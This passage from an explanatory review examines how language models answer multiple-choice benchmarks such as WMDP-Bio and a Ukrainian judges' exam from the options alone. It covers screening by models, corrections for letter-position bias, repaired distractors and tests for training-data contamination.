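The 868 WMDP-Bio questions could have the same problem, because O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three screening models answered it correctly from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 shared successes from each model's total leaves scores of about 33.5% for Llama 3.3, 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2 on the remaining questions. These scores are close to chance partly because the researchers used the same models to select the questions. A different model might find answers that these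 three missed.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested whether models could answer from the options alone, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. Many of the options are complete legal statements. Picking the longest option works on WMDP-Bio, but here it is right only 27.8% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 38.3% from the options alone.

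Ovcharov showed Haiku each set of options eight times, in random orders, and removed a question if Haiku chose the right answer at least five times. This left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4%. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the screening, answered 51.5% of them correctly without seeing the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, GPT-5.4 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%.

The screening did find questions with a general weakness. On a sample of the rejected questions, 11 of 12 other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% from the options alone. But the screening missed questions that only a stronger model could answer. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on the questions that Haiku's screening had kept when it could see the question text, so it presumably recognised many true legal statements that Haiku could not.

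This matters less for O'Brien and colleagues' own models, which are smaller than the three screening models and were trained on less text. But if someone uses the 868 questions to test a much stronger model, a high score could come partly from cues that the screening models missed or knowledge they lacked.

### Separating content from position

A choices-only score can also exceed 25% because of a preference for certain letters. On the screened questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% by answering A 92% of the time. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated the score that each model's habits alone would earn:

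score from habit = Σ (share of the model's answers in slot j) × (share of right answers in slot j)

The right answer was A in 29.0% of the questions, so Llama's habit of favoring A would by itself score 28.7%, only half a point below its actual score. GPT-5.6 spread its answers evenly across the letters and scored 26.5 points more than that spread alone would produce. Of the 18 models not used in the screening, only the four named above beat the score expected from their letter habits by more than 3.1 points.

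A second method removes the effect of position by design. Ovcharov took 400 screened questions and showed each set of options four times, with the right answer in slot A, then B, C and D. Suppose that a model ignores what the options say and picks slot A with probability q(A), slot B with probability q(B), and so on. When the right answer is in slot A, the model is right exactly when it picks A, so its accuracy is q(A). The same applies to the other slots:

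accuracy at A + accuracy at B + accuracy at C + accuracy at D = q(A) + q(B) + q(C) + q(D) = 1

If a model chooses by position alone, its probabilities of picking each of the four slots sum to 1, because it always picks exactly one. Its average accuracy with the correct answer placed in each slot in turn is therefore 25%, however strongly it favors some slots. An average reliably above 25% means that the content of the options affected the model's choices.

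| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Position-free estimate (average) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1% | 23.9% to 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7% | 32.5% to 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2% | 46.1% to 54.2% |

Sonnet's scores show why the correction is useful. It scored 12.2% when the right answer was in slot A and 65.0% when it was in slot D, so a test with one placement could have given almost any score in between. Its average still shows that it used the content.

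A model with a sum of 1 may still be using the content, because the content might lead it to the right answer on some questions and to a tempting wrong one on others. Haiku's 20.4% is an example of content lowering a score, since the screening kept the questions on which Haiku tended to choose a wrong option.

### Repairing the options

Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions from the same area of law. Sonnet's choices-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its score with the question visible fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. Ovcharov considers the new version just as exploitable, because a model could avoid the option Sonnet prefers. But rejecting Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would score (100 − 16.8) / 3, or about 27.7%, compared with 25% for guessing among all four. The repair therefore worked better than Ovcharov suggests,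 although a model trained on such items might find a better way to use the pattern.

The format of some tests avoids this problem. In the four-option part of LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the question lists several statements and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% when they saw these options without the question. This format would suit some WMDP-Bio questions, but it tests whether a model can judge statements, not whether it can supply the answer.

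### Has the model seen the test before?

A model may also recognise an answer because the test was in its training data (contamination). WMDP became public in March 2024, and O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 among their three screening models because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023. Llama 3.3 had the highest choices-only score, so training on later text is unlikely to be the main reason the other two models did well.

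People who cannot search a model's training data can ask the model to restore a missing part of the test. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) did this with six models and 513 MMLU questions in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* They hid one wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked it to write the missing text. On average, the models reproduced the text exactly 14.2% of the time and matched at least half of its tokens 45.8% of the time.

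Hiding a wrong option makes a better test than hiding the right one, because a model that knows the subject could work out the right answer. Some wrong options are still easy to predict. If the visible options are "the first only", "the second only" and "both", the missing one is probably "neither". Reddy and Karmakar's assumption that a model would almost never restore the exact wording without having seen the question is therefore too strong. The partial matches are even weaker evidence that a model has seen the question, because options for the same question often share many words.

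DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%, but no exact ones. It also never restored a word hidden in a question, which the other models did at least half the time. Reddy and Karmakar take this as a sign of diffuse memory. A simpler explanation may be that R1 added other text to its answers, which would prevent exact matches even when it had the right words.

Ovcharov used a stricter version with the legal questions, which had been public since July 2024. This version counted only near-verbatim matches to hidden options of at least 20 characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored 8.6% of these options and GPT-5.4 restored 6.4%, so both models may have seen some of the test.

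Ovcharov then checked whether the models' choices-only success came from these questions. Without seeing the question, Gemini scored 3.3 points lower on the items it could restore than on the others, and GPT-5.4 scored 5.3 points lower. If memory explained the success, both models should have scored higher on the items they could restore. But the samples were small, and the 95% interval for both models runs from at least about 20 points lower to 14 points higher, so the check cannot rule out a moderate effect of memory.
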